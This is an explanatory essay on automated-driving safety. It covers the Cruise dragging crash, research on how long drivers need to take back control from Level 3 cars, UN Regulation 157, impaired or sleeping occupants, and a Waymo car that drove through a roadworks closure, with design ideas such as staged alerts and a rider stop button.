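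### The Cruise crash of October 2023

In the best-known case of a harmful minimal risk manoeuvre, the car had already stopped. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. According to Cruise, the car could not have avoided hitting her. Fortune (2024) reports that the car stopped, wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and began to pull over while she was trapped beneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), and she survived with severe injuries.

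The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the crash and found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and misjudged its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Having misunderstood the crash, the car tried to clear the lane, which is often sensible after a minor side collision. If it had stayed where it was, it would not have dragged her.

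Cruise faced consequences partly because its early disclosures were incomplete. It initially told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman but not that it had then dragged her, according to documents described by Fortune. California's Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission suspended the company's permits, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024). The finding in that headline came from a law firm that Cruise had hired. Cruise paused its driverless service in all markets, its chief executive and other senior managers resigned, and the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). Cruise also cut 24% of its workforce.

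Pulling over after a collision, the decision that went wrong, is still part of automated driving. Waymo's letter says its cars do this when they detect a collision, whether or not a remote person has confirmed it. This is safe only if the car first establishes that nobody is underneath or caught against it, and the letter does not describe how the car checks.

### Stopping, creeping forward or continuing

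Once a car has stopped, a rough comparison can show whether it should move. Let r be the chance per minute that another vehicle hits it, T the expected wait for help in minutes, and m the chance that moving causes a crash. If the possible crashes are equally serious, moving is the lower risk when

r × T > m.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of waiting, r, is 0.1% per minute on a freeway and 0.005% per minute on a city street, and that the risk of moving, m, is 0.5% on both. The car should move if help is more than 5 minutes away on the freeway, or more than 100 minutes away in the city. Waymo says its remote assistants usually answer within seconds, and a ten-second wait on the freeway would add a risk of about 0.02%. But if nobody answers and a field crew needs 20 minutes to reach the freeway, the risk of waiting rises to 2%, four times the risk of moving.

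The value of m depends on the information the car has. After contact with a person, or with something the car cannot identify, m may be close to 100%, so the car should stop and stay put until someone has checked. On the city street, stopping short of the cones and asking for help is probably the best choice, because waiting there does little harm. Creeping forward carries the lowest risk when the car has stopped in fast traffic, its sensors and steering work, and it can detect a clear space a short distance away. Continuing is best when only the data link has failed, or when the car has good evidence that the left lane is open and can follow other traffic through it at reduced speed.

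On the freeway with no shoulder, a car that reaches the cones without that evidence has no good option left. Ideally, it would have taken the last exit. Kröger and Brettin suggest the stricter rule that a car should not drive itself on roads where its minimal risk manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable place. That would rule out automated driving on this stretch even on nights without roadworks, since a sensor can fail at any time.

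## Handing control to the person in the driver's seat

When a Level 3 car reaches a closure on a freeway with no shoulder, its automated driving system (ADS) can issue a takeover request to the person at the wheel. That person can then drive past the roadworks instead of leaving the car stopped in a live lane. Researchers have measured such takeovers in well over a hundred experiments, mostly with drivers who were awake and sober.

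### Between the alert and steady driving

If the fallback-ready user is watching a film when the car detects the closure in the night scene, they have to notice the alert, look up, put their hands on the wheel and a foot on the pedals, work out what the cones and the arrow board mean, and choose and carry out a manoeuvre. Even after they take over, their steering takes a while to settle.

Drivers usually have their hands ready well before they understand the scene. In measurements at the Technical University of Munich, drivers first looked at the road less than a second after the alert and first touched the wheel at 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that the time people need to get physically ready changes little from one situation to another, perhaps because the movement is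 largely a reflex. The time they need to understand the scene varies more. Reaching for the wheel takes the same movement on an empty road as at roadworks, but at roadworks the driver also has to check the mirrors, find the open lane and decide which sign to follow.

Holding a phone or magazine can change this order, because the driver has to put it down first. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to perceive and process the alert.

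Steering or braking early can itself be a hazard, because some systems switch off as soon as the person does either. In the simulator study in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), pressing the brake pedal immediately gives the driver control of both steering and speed. A startled person may therefore be driving before they know what is ahead.

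The usual measure of takeover time misses this problem. It runs from the alert to the first deliberate input, which many teams define as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10%. If the person at the cones steered along the old painted line through the gap two seconds after the alert, an experiment would record a fast takeover.

### Five seconds or seven

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports an influential experiment with 32 BMW employees in the company's simulator. The car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane freeway while each participant worked on a visual task on a screen. The researchers told participants that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it gave an alert. Then the vehicle ahead swerved, revealing a crash in the right lane, and a tone sounded at the same moment.

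Half of the group had 5 seconds (about 167 metres) before they would reach the crash, and half had 7 seconds (about 233 metres). Drivers with 5 seconds first braked after 2.1 seconds on average and first steered after 2.3. Those with 7 seconds first braked after 3.1 seconds and first steered after 3.7. The drivers with more time therefore used part of the extra two seconds to decide and kept the rest for the manoeuvre.

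The manoeuvres were rough in both groups. Peak acceleration, which includes braking and swerving, averaged 6.8 m/s² with the shorter budget and 5.7 m/s² with the longer one, but the difference was not statistically significant. A separate group who drove the same route themselves averaged 2.9 and 1.8 m/s². Three people in the 5-second group stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the middle lane was empty. Most people in both groups did not look over their shoulder before changing lanes, so they could have hit a car in the blind spot.

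A 7-second time budget later became common in research. Alexander Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, cites this experiment as showing that drivers need at least 7 seconds of warning to resume control safely. The experiment gives little reason to think 7 seconds is enough. Gold and colleagues concluded that the two extra seconds could not fully compensate for the driver's lack of involvement beforehand. Their sample was also young and small, with 28 automated drives and 13 manual ones in the analysis.

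### Forty seconds to settle

Gold and colleagues measured the first few seconds of a takeover, while Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, followed drivers for a minute after the automation switched off. They analysed data from 37 people on a simulated motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h). The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds or more in another. Drivers got no advance warning in either drive.

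For about 10 seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections. The number then rose sharply and steadied only after 35 to 40 seconds, by which time the car had travelled more than a kilometre. The drivers' gaze also stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds when inattention had triggered the switch-off, but it was steadier after the predictable switch-offs.

This does not mean that a driver needs 40 seconds before they can steer at all. The car was already in the centre of its lane on a gently curving road, so drivers probably had little to correct at first. But someone who takes over 10 to 15 seconds before a row of cones may well reach the cones while their steering is least steady. Each drive ended with three lanes narrowing to one, in some cases for roadworks, but the published analysis covers the first ordinary switch-off instead.

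### How slow some takeovers are

Drivers take even longer to respond when nothing seems urgent. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph, once while they monitored the system and once while they read. A voice asked each person to take over about a dozen times per drive, and the researchers told them to do so only when they felt it was safe.

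In Eriksson's thesis, the median takeover time was 4.6 seconds for people who were monitoring and 6.1 seconds for people who were reading. The slowest takeovers in those groups took 25.8 and 21.0 seconds, respectively. Response times often fit a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. A log-normal curve with the readers' median and interquartile range would put about 4% of takeovers beyond 10 seconds. The 21-second takeover is so far out on that curve that the real tail is probably heavier.

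Drivers in this experiment had no deadline, so their times partly reflect preference. The times still show why a manufacturer should not design for the median driver. If 4% of drivers needed more than 10 seconds at a real closure, a 10-second time budget would end before they were in control.

### The average of 129 studies

The largest synthesis, by Zhang and colleagues, covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, but the individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Drivers take longer when they have more time, so a low average may only mean that the experiment gave them little time.

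Some effects on takeover time were large enough to matter for design. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds, while a visual task without a handheld device added only about 0.3 seconds. Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster to alerts with sound or vibration than to purely visual alerts, although few studies made that comparison. Surrounding traffic added about half a second. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over.

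Drivers take over faster with practice, which suggests that many experiments underestimate takeover times. A participant may take over a dozen times in an hour, whereas the owner of a reliable Level 3 car might go weeks between requests, so the owner's takeover will be more like a participant's first. The averages also leave out people who did not respond at all. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes come from the extremes of the distribution, and that their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget.

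### Takeovers at roadworks

In Gold and colleagues' experiment, the correct action was fairly obvious once the driver looked up. The crash blocked one lane and the next lane was empty, so either braking or changing lanes would have worked. Roadworks in experiments can be just as clear. The work zone in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling*, for example, fills the leftmost of four lanes, and the car approaches it at 100 km/h.

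Eriksson's thesis describes a 2014 experiment by Naujoks and colleagues in which the automation handed control back to the driver at missing lane lines, the start of a work zone or a curve. Average takeover times reached 6.9 seconds. Drivers may have felt little urgency, because the car was travelling at only 50 km/h and would have taken about 13 seconds to cross the lane markings.

What drivers do before the alert also affects the takeover. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, gave 32 drivers either 4 or 8 seconds' warning before a motorway construction area. Drivers had one set task in some trials and could switch between activities in others, as an owner would. With a free choice, their median trust in the system rose from 71 to 78 out of 100, while their feeling of readiness fell from 62 to 52. The median driver with a free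 choice did not look at traffic at all in the 20 seconds before the alert.

Letting drivers choose their own activities also changed the relationship between how absorbed they were and collisions, but had no clear effect on the relationship between absorption and reaction time. An experiment that measured only reaction time would have missed this difference. Experiments that assign a single task may therefore make Level 3 drivers look readier to take over than they will be in their own cars.

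Some of the evidence is favourable. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2025) summarises a simulator experiment on lane changes before a closure, in which people with Level 3 automation were less likely to crash than people without it. The infrastructure warned of the closure, so the result applies best to roadworks the driver knows about in advance.

The night scene is harder because the signs, cones and painted lines conflict, and the driver also has to decide which to follow. That probably takes longer than recognising a crashed car, and a hurried decision is more likely to be wrong.

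### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared takeovers in the Southampton simulator with takeovers on English motorways, where 12 people drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot. The median takeover time was 3.1 seconds on the road and 4.6 seconds in the simulator. The researchers found strong correlations between the two sets of times, but they sorted each set from shortest to longest before comparing them, which makes a high correlation almost inevitable.

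The faster takeover times on the road don't show that owners of Level 3 cars would also be faster. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so the drivers were still responsible for watching the road. They also had extra training and a safety driver beside them. They could take over by pressing the brake, whereas people in the simulator had to press a button on a screen.

Simulators are most useful for comparing conditions, such as whether holding a phone slows people down. They are less reliable for measuring exactly how many seconds a takeover takes, and they provide very little evidence about rare failures. The measured times could be too long, because people may respond less urgently when a crash cannot hurt them, or too short, because people may be more alert when they know an experimenter is planning something.

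### How far ahead the car must recognise the closure

A time budget is useful only if the car detects the problem early enough to provide it. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests in which two real cars drifted out of their lanes. The alerts came only about half a second before the cars left the lane, too late for a driver who was relying on them.

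The faster a car is moving, the more road it covers in a given time budget. The stopping distances below assume the car holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Time or manoeuvre | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 117 m | 253 m |
| 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| 10 seconds, then a stop | 201 m | 524 m |
| 40 seconds | 667 m | 1,444 m |

A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. At that distance, a cone 75 centimetres tall takes up only about 0.12 degrees of the view. It would appear about 5 pixels tall in a camera that spreads 3,840 pixels across 100 degrees, and about 15 pixels tall in one with a 30-degree telephoto view. At 167 metres, it would appear more than twice as tall. Ghosh and colleagues' detector did much worse on small objects than on large ones, so the first cones are probably a poor basis for a 10-second warning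 at 130 km/h.

One Hungarian layout puts the first warning sign 1,000 metres before the lane closure, which is 28 seconds away at 130 km/h. If the car reads that sign, it can easily give the driver 10 seconds to take over. If it misses the sign and recognises the closure only when the cones are 150 metres away, the driver has about 4 seconds.

A data feed can give much more notice. If the car responds to an entry 2 kilometres before the closure, the driver has 55 seconds at 130 km/h, enough to finish a message, sit up and watch the traffic for a while. Errors in the entry matter more at high speed. If the closure starts 200 metres earlier than the feed indicates, the driver loses 5.5 seconds.

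### The transition demand in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 was the first international regulation for Level 3 driving. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that physically separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway route, the regulation requires the car to issue its transition demand, or takeover request, early enough that the car could still stop before the event if the driver did nothing. For an unplanned event, such as road construction, the regulation requires the car to issue the demand when it detects the event.

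The car has to keep driving while it waits for the driver, although it may slow down. It must escalate the warning within 4 seconds of starting it. If the driver still does not take over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s² with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the takeover demand before beginning this manoeuvre, unless the car or its automation has a severe failure. It must still respond to an imminent collision.

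The 10 seconds are therefore a minimum waiting period for an unresponsive driver, and do not guarantee that the car will recognise roadworks 10 seconds before it reaches them. At 130 km/h, a car that held its speed for 10 seconds and then braked at 4 m/s² would need 524 metres to stop, much more than it may have after detecting an unexpected row of cones. If it braked gently at 2 m/s² from the start of the demand, and then at 4 m/s² after 10 seconds, it would need about 290 metres. Slowing immediately shortens the stopping distance by more than 200 metres, but makes the car slower than the traffic behind it.

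The distinction between planned and unplanned events is less clear for roadworks than the regulation's example suggests. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a UK government study with 97 drivers, describes the takeover requests in its roadworks scenario as planned. The car is travelling at 68 mph and issues the request when a roadworks sign appears. A closure in a reliable data feed is arguably planned too, because the car could receive the data before the trip. If regulators took that view, the car would have to issue its takeover demand early enough that it could still stop before the cones.

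### The Level 3 cars that reached buyers

Mercedes-Benz began selling its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022 for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and raised the limit to 95 km/h in 2025. BMW introduced a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 60 km/h in its 7 Series in 2024. These limits make a takeover much easier than it would be at 130 km/h. A car at 95 km/h covers 264 metres in 10 seconds.

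Drive Pilot's operating conditions in the United States excluded construction zones, so a driver would have to take over before the roadworks and drive through them. The system still had to recognise the roadworks in advance, but it did not have to work out which lane was open. Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class that it introduced in January 2026, four years after the option first appeared.

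### Earlier, clearer and more gradual handovers

The simplest improvement is to warn the driver earlier. Liang and colleagues found that researchers recommend time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. In the experiments behind those recommendations, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to respond and had another 6 seconds to spare. They therefore propose that a car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer, so that someone holding a phone gets more time than someone looking at the road.

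The car can lengthen the time budget this way only if it already knows about the closure. If it first detects the cones 150 metres away and predicts that the driver needs 9 seconds, it has to slow down to provide that time. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may mistake very early warnings for false alarms, and that outcomes get worse when the budget is unnecessarily long. A feed that lists cancelled roadworks would also trigger warnings about closures that don't exist.

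A staged alert could reduce this conflict. *When there is no rush to take over* tested one with 32 drivers at freeway exits, where the request began as information, then became a warning and finally a command. At roadworks, the first stage could begin 2 kilometres before a closure listed in the feed, when the car has not yet confirmed that the closure is active. If the notice proves needless, the driver has only had to glance at it. The command could wait until the car reads a sign or detects an arrow board. This seems the most promising design for planned work, although exits are easier to handle because they stay in the same place.

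An alert can also include the reason the car needs help. Zhang and colleagues found that alerts showing where a hazard was did not make takeovers faster on average, but they note that such alerts could still improve what drivers do. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) tested a related idea on complex city streets. Showing drivers what the car perceived made them switch off the automation less often, without delaying their response when they had to take over. At the cones, "lane closed ahead, signs conflict" would prepare the driver better than a chime, but a display that wrongly marked the right lane as open could mislead the driver.

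Another approach is shared control, in which the car and the driver both operate the controls for a time. This could keep a reflexive tap on the brake from handing the driver the whole task at once. But lane keeping that follows the old painted lines would pull the car towards the closed lane just as the driver tried to steer left. The car would do better to keep emergency braking active and give up steering completely once the driver has a firm hold of the wheel.

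### Whether to rely on a fallback-ready user

The person in the driver's seat has some clear advantages over a remote operator. They see the road directly, with no data link to fail, and can drive through the roadworks as soon as they understand them. Drivers do this every day without training on each new layout. With a minute's warning of the closure, even the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have taken over with more than 30 seconds to spare, although their steering might not have fully settled by then.

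The case for handing control to the driver is much weaker when a closure appears unexpectedly at high speed. Most people would have their hands on the wheel in time, but they would have to choose a lane before they had fully taken in the situation, and some would choose badly. Better automation may make this worse by making takeovers rarer and drivers more willing to ignore the road. A fallback-ready user also offers little protection against a car that fails to recognise roadworks, because the user has no duty to watch for its mistakes.

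Carmakers can reasonably rely on the person to continue a trip, but not to prevent every crash. Some people will miss a request to take over even if the law holds them liable, so the car has to remain safe without them. On a freeway with no shoulder, it would have to slow down early, find a tolerable place to stop and get there by itself. A Level 3 car that could do this reliably would have much of what Level 4 requires.

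## Occupants who are asleep, drunk or unable to drive

People who should not drive have some of the strongest reasons to want an automated car. *Investigating the Effects of Alcohol Consumption on Manual and Automated Driving* (Dong, Cha and colleagues, 2024) cites official estimates that people in the United States drove while impaired by alcohol 147 million times in 2018, and that crashes involving drunk drivers kill 29 people there a day. A car that took drunk people home by itself could prevent many of those deaths. A Level 3 car is a poor substitute because it may need its occupant to take over at traffic cones, where even a sober and rested driver might choose the wrong lane.

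This conflict applies more to private cars than to robotaxis. The fallback-ready user of a Level 3 car has to stay fit to drive for the whole trip, even while the automated driving system (ADS) is driving. A robotaxi rider has no driving role, so the car drives no worse if the rider is drunk or asleep. However, nobody on board can correct the car if it makes a mistake.

### Takeovers after drinking

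Wiedemann, Naujoks and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of different alcohol levels on take-over performance in conditionally automated driving*, tested 36 drivers in a simulator after a placebo or enough alcohol to reach a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05% or 0.08%. A simple task kept their attention off the road until the system prompted them to take over. The drive included seven takeover events, such as a pedestrian crossing the road.

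At a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, the legal limit in most US states, the drivers needed longer to take over and then controlled their speed and lane position less well. At 0.05%, they did slightly worse on fewer measures, and the differences could have been due to chance. With 36 drivers, this is weak evidence that 0.05% is safe. The experiment also tested no level above 0.08%, and many people who leave a bar too drunk to drive are well above that.

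Very little other evidence exists. Dong and colleagues reviewed 53 articles on alcohol and driving, from a search that ended in 2021, and counted only two as studies of automated driving. One was the experiment by Wiedemann and colleagues. The other, from 2014, measured skills such as lane keeping, and "automated" in its title probably refers to well-practised human habits rather than self-driving cars.

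Experiments on ordinary driving suggest how a drunk driver might mishandle a takeover. Drivers who had been drinking noticed signs and pedestrians later, misjudged their speed, braked later and harder, and steered too sharply in response to hazards. In the night scene, such a driver might see the arrow board late and swerve. Dong and colleagues don't describe any experiment in which drunk drivers had to choose between contradictory signs, so alcohol's effect on their judgement of the scene is less certain than its effect on their reactions and steering.

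People on their way home from a bar are often tired as well. In a laboratory pilot study that Hansen (2025) describes, alcohol worsened impairment throughout a period of sleep loss.

### Waking up to a takeover request

People are slow and confused for a while after they wake, a state called sleep inertia. Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, used scalp electrodes to confirm that drivers were asleep before the car signaled them to take over. After waking, the drivers made driving errors, as defined by a standard rating scale. *Resync* (2021), a paper on waking people in automated cars, summarizes two such experiments. Drivers took about 3 seconds longer to react after sleep and drove significantly worse if they had only 15 seconds to take over, but 60 seconds should be enough.

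A car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 2.2 kilometres in 60 seconds, so a data-feed warning 2 kilometres before a closure would come slightly too late for a sleeping driver who needs that long to take over. If the car doesn't recognise the closure until it detects the cones, the sleeper can't help. The driver also spends part of the minute getting into position. *Sleep and take-over in automated driving* (2020) argues that the few seconds distracted drivers need in experiments are not enough to adjust the seat, regain control and recover from sleep.

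How deeply the person was sleeping also matters. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator experiment in which 24 people, most of them short of sleep, had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to nap in a seat that reclined to 45 degrees. The seat then rose, and a voice told them to take over within 30 seconds. The length of the nap made little difference, but people made more driving errors if they had been in the deeper stages of sleep, N2 and N3, just before the alert. The clearest delay in taking over, however, came after the lightest stage, N1. Measuring only takeover time would therefore not have identified the people who drove worst.

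After deeper sleep, the drivers' brain activity still showed signs of drowsiness, but their heart rate went up. Tomzig and colleagues suggest that the stress of having to act at once caused the increase. A car that used a fast heartbeat as a sign of alertness could therefore hand control to someone who was still drowsy.

These drivers took over on a straight, empty rural road, so the experiment didn't test whether they could work out a confusing scene. Tomzig and colleagues mention a 2011 Air Canada flight on which the first officer returned to duty less than a minute after waking from a nap. The officer wrongly believed that an oncoming aircraft was on a collision course and pushed the plane into a dive, injuring passengers. A driver who has just woken up could likewise react quickly to a row of fallen cones but misjudge the situation. Aviation guidelines recommend that pilots wait 15 to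 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty.

Some of the effects of having just woken wear off quickly. In *Differential effects of driver sleepiness and sleep inertia on driving behavior*, Wörle, Metz and colleagues compared people who had just woken with people who were sleepy but had not slept, during a 10-minute drive. Both groups had trouble keeping a steady speed and lane position at first. The people who had napped soon steered better and slowed down to compensate, while the sleepy drivers did neither. A nap that ends well before the car reaches roadworks may therefore be safer than fighting sleep for an hour.

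### Tired drivers with nothing to do

Automation can also make an ordinary driver sleepy. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared people supervising a self-driving car with people driving manually, all on their usual sleep schedules. Those supervising felt sleepier, reacted more slowly, had more lapses of attention and fell asleep involuntarily more often.

A long trip does not always have this effect. In *From partial and high automation to manual driving* (Naujoks, Höfling and colleagues, 2018), 64 people spent one or two hours in simulated automated driving and could use their own smartphones. The length of the drive did not affect how well they took over. The phones may explain the difference, because they gave people something to do besides watch the road.

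*When Context Dominates* (2026) also suggests that drivers with no task may be less consistently ready to take over than drivers with a controlled mental task. However, Zhang and colleagues found that holding a device adds more than a second to a takeover. The best activity is therefore probably a hands-free one that the car can interrupt, such as a podcast or a quiz on the car's own screen. In *When Context Dominates*, the type of hazard mattered more than the driver's state. Drivers took longer and varied more with hazards involving pedestrians than with a stationary crash, so workers moving among the cones could make a takeover harder.

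### What a car can tell about its driver

A driver-monitoring camera usually sits on the dashboard or steering column and measures how wide the driver's eyes are open, where they are looking and how large the pupils are. Sensors in the steering system can detect erratic corrections or a hand on the wheel. Steering patterns are little help during Level 3 driving, because the ADS makes the corrections.

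Closed eyes and a slumped head make sleep fairly easy to detect, but a camera cannot directly measure how deep it is. Tomzig and colleagues needed scalp electrodes and an expert to tell the stages of sleep apart. Other states can also impair a takeover. *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* lists distraction, fatigue, anger and frustration, each of which may look different to a camera.

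Drunkenness is much harder to detect than sleep. Eichelberger, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Is in-vehicle technology better than humans at identifying alcohol impairment*, tested 36 adults in a simulator, sober and at four levels of alcohol. They compared a camera system with police officers who watched videos of the same people. Both scored 0.75 at identifying people at or above 0.05 grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. At a threshold of 0.08 grams, the camera scored 0.63 and the officers 0.64, perhaps because people just above and just below that threshold look much alike.

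A score of 0.75 is too low for a system that might prevent a car from driving. If the measurements for impaired and unimpaired drivers form bell curves of equal width, a system that caught 90% of impaired drivers would also flag about 63% of unimpaired ones. If it flagged only 5% of unimpaired drivers, it would catch only about a quarter of impaired ones. The camera was better at estimating how much people weaved in their lane, which may matter more to safety than the exact amount of alcohol. But the people in this test were driving, and an occupant's weaving can't be estimated while an ADS is steering.

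Breath and touch sensors measure alcohol more directly. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving supports such devices, and its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) gives an initial cost of $150 to $200 for one breath-based system. A 2021 US law required NHTSA to mandate technology in new cars that detects impairment passively, without the driver having to blow into a tube. NHTSA's report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), concludes that current systems lack the necessary "precision, speed, and reliability", as quoted in Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready*, which argues against the requirement. According to Carscoops' *Federally Mandated Driver Surveillance Tech Faces Delay After New Findings*, NHTSA reviewed breath sensors, touch sensors, cameras and software that detects erratic steering, and none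 met the legal standard.

### Finding an unfit person in the middle of a trip

UN Regulation No. 157 already requires Level 3 cars to check that the driver is available. The car must have detected at least two signs of this in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a head movement or use of the controls. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after 15 seconds at most it issues a takeover request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits another 10 seconds, so it could drive for about 55 seconds after the driver's last sign of being awake, or 2 kilometres at 130 km/h. A drunk driver who is blinking and moving would pass the check.

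Once a car detects an unfit driver, it can issue a warning, slow down, stop in the lane or on the shoulder, or use an interlock to keep the engine from starting or the car from shifting into gear, according to NHTSA. The agency is still researching how well these measures work and what unintended effects they might have. Interlocks are useful only before the trip. On a motorway, the car can wake a sleeping driver early, but a drunk driver will still be unfit to drive once awake.

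The car should therefore act long before it reaches the roadworks. If it has information about a closure 5 kilometres ahead and can't confirm that the driver is fit, it could stop at a rest area or on a wide shoulder while the road is still simple. If it waits until it reaches the cones, it may have to hand control to a driver who may be unfit or stop in a bad place.

### People who cannot take over at all

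Children, blind people and adults without a licence can't travel independently in a Level 3 car because they can't legally or safely take over the driving, even with better driver monitoring.

Many disabled people drive, however, and could be good fallback-ready users if the design suited them. A driver who uses hand controls needs to be able to take over with them, and the driver-monitoring software must not treat an unusual posture as a sign that the driver is unfit. A deaf driver needs an alert that vibrates, since a light alone is easy to miss.

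A robotaxi can carry people who are asleep, drunk or unable to drive, but it can't rely on them to notice a problem or get themselves out of one. A blind rider may not know that the car has passed through a row of cones. A child might open the door into moving traffic, and a wheelchair user may need a ramp and a clear pavement to get out. A stopping place that suits an able-bodied adult could leave any of them stuck.

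### Robotaxi riders who do not wake up

A sleeping robotaxi rider usually causes no problem until the car arrives. The Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) describes a Los Angeles man who fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo trip. A remote worker tried to wake him through the speakers, then called 911. He woke when firefighters opened the door, nearly an hour after the trip ended.

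Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 in 2025. Only about 3% of the Austin calls ended with someone going to hospital. The calls still take up ambulance crews, because dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack if the remote worker can't tell whether the rider is breathing. A sensor that reliably detected breathing could allow a smaller response to many of these calls, although a breathing person may still be seriously ill.

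If the car is stuck at roadworks and the rider doesn't respond, staff can't ask what is outside or whether the rider could get out safely. They may also have to handle a possible medical emergency in a place that an ambulance can't easily reach.

### Twenty seconds in a closed lane

An awake rider may notice an error that the car has failed to detect. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo from San Mateo to San Francisco in May 2026 when it reached a merge at roadworks on Highway 101. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) connects the trip with the seven Bay Area incidents listed in Waymo's first freeway recall, all on 18 May. Slade said the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up. A highway patrol car followed, and an officer shouted at the Waymo to stop.

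In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, Slade put the speed at 70 mph (113 km/h) and said the car sped up for roughly 20 seconds. He said that nobody answered when they needed help, and that they couldn't reach the driver's seat in time or open the doors. A Waymo employee came on the line only after the car had left the freeway and pulled over on a residential street, and she asked whether they wanted to continue the trip.

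This is one frightened passenger's account, and his estimates of speed and time may be wrong. But it agrees with Waymo's filing on the main point, that both riders knew something was wrong while the software kept driving.

### What a stop button could do

A call to support would probably not have been enough. Waymo riders can call through a tablet in the car, and Zoox has an emergency call button above the passengers, but even a quick conversation takes up much of 20 seconds. The person who answers must also be able to see the road and tell the car to slow down or stop. Opening the doors at 113 km/h would have been far more dangerous than staying inside.

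A stop button could have helped, but not instantly. If the couple had taken 5 seconds to press it and the car had then braked gently at 2 m/s², it would have stopped after another 16 seconds, about 400 metres past the cones. Braking at 4 m/s² instead would have stopped it after 8 seconds, about 280 metres past the cones. Even the gentler braking would have cut the speed to 77 km/h within 5 seconds of the press, giving workers more time to get out of the way.

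A stop is most useful when the danger is in front of the car and little traffic is behind it, as in a closed lane. Stopping in a live freeway lane could cause a rear-end crash, and stopping on a railway crossing could be fatal. A rider, especially one who is drunk or has just woken up, may also think the car is lost when it is correctly following a diversion onto the wrong side of the road.

A button that asks the car to pull over when it is safe would be a compromise, but it leaves the ADS to decide what is safe when the ADS may have misread the road. A better design would treat a press as evidence about the road. In the earlier example, the software estimates a 0.0005 chance that the lane is closed, below the 0.001 threshold for requesting remote assistance. Suppose riders press the button 30% of the time when the car wrongly enters a closed lane, but only 1% of the time when it correctly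 drives past cones. A press is then 30 times as likely if the lane is closed, so it raises the estimate to about 0.015, well above the threshold.

Pressing a button once could make the car slow down, contact a remote assistant and look for a place to stop. Holding it could stop the car in its lane, after a spoken warning if traffic is close behind. Once the car has stopped, riders should be able to open the doors without permission, in case it catches fire. On a freeway, the car should tell them which side faces traffic and that they may be safer inside. A sleeping rider wouldn't press the button, so it can't replace the car's own safeguards.

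### Refuse, keep alert or do without the occupant

Refusing a trip is safest while the car is still parked. A Level 3 car that detects a drunk person could refuse to start. But if it switches off only the automation, the person may drive home manually, and would then be driving for the whole trip instead of a few minutes. Allowing the automation is also risky, because people may drink more readily if they believe the car will keep them safe. Blocking both manual and automated driving makes more sense if the car can detect alcohol reliably, but current sensors would strand many sober drivers.

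A suitable task can probably keep a rested driver from falling asleep, but it can't counter the effects of alcohol. If carmakers let drivers sleep, they would have to allow time for them to wake up. With the 15 minutes recommended for pilots, a car travelling at 130 km/h would need to wake its driver about 33 kilometres before a closure. That is possible for roadworks listed in a reliable data feed, but not for cones that the car discovers on the way.

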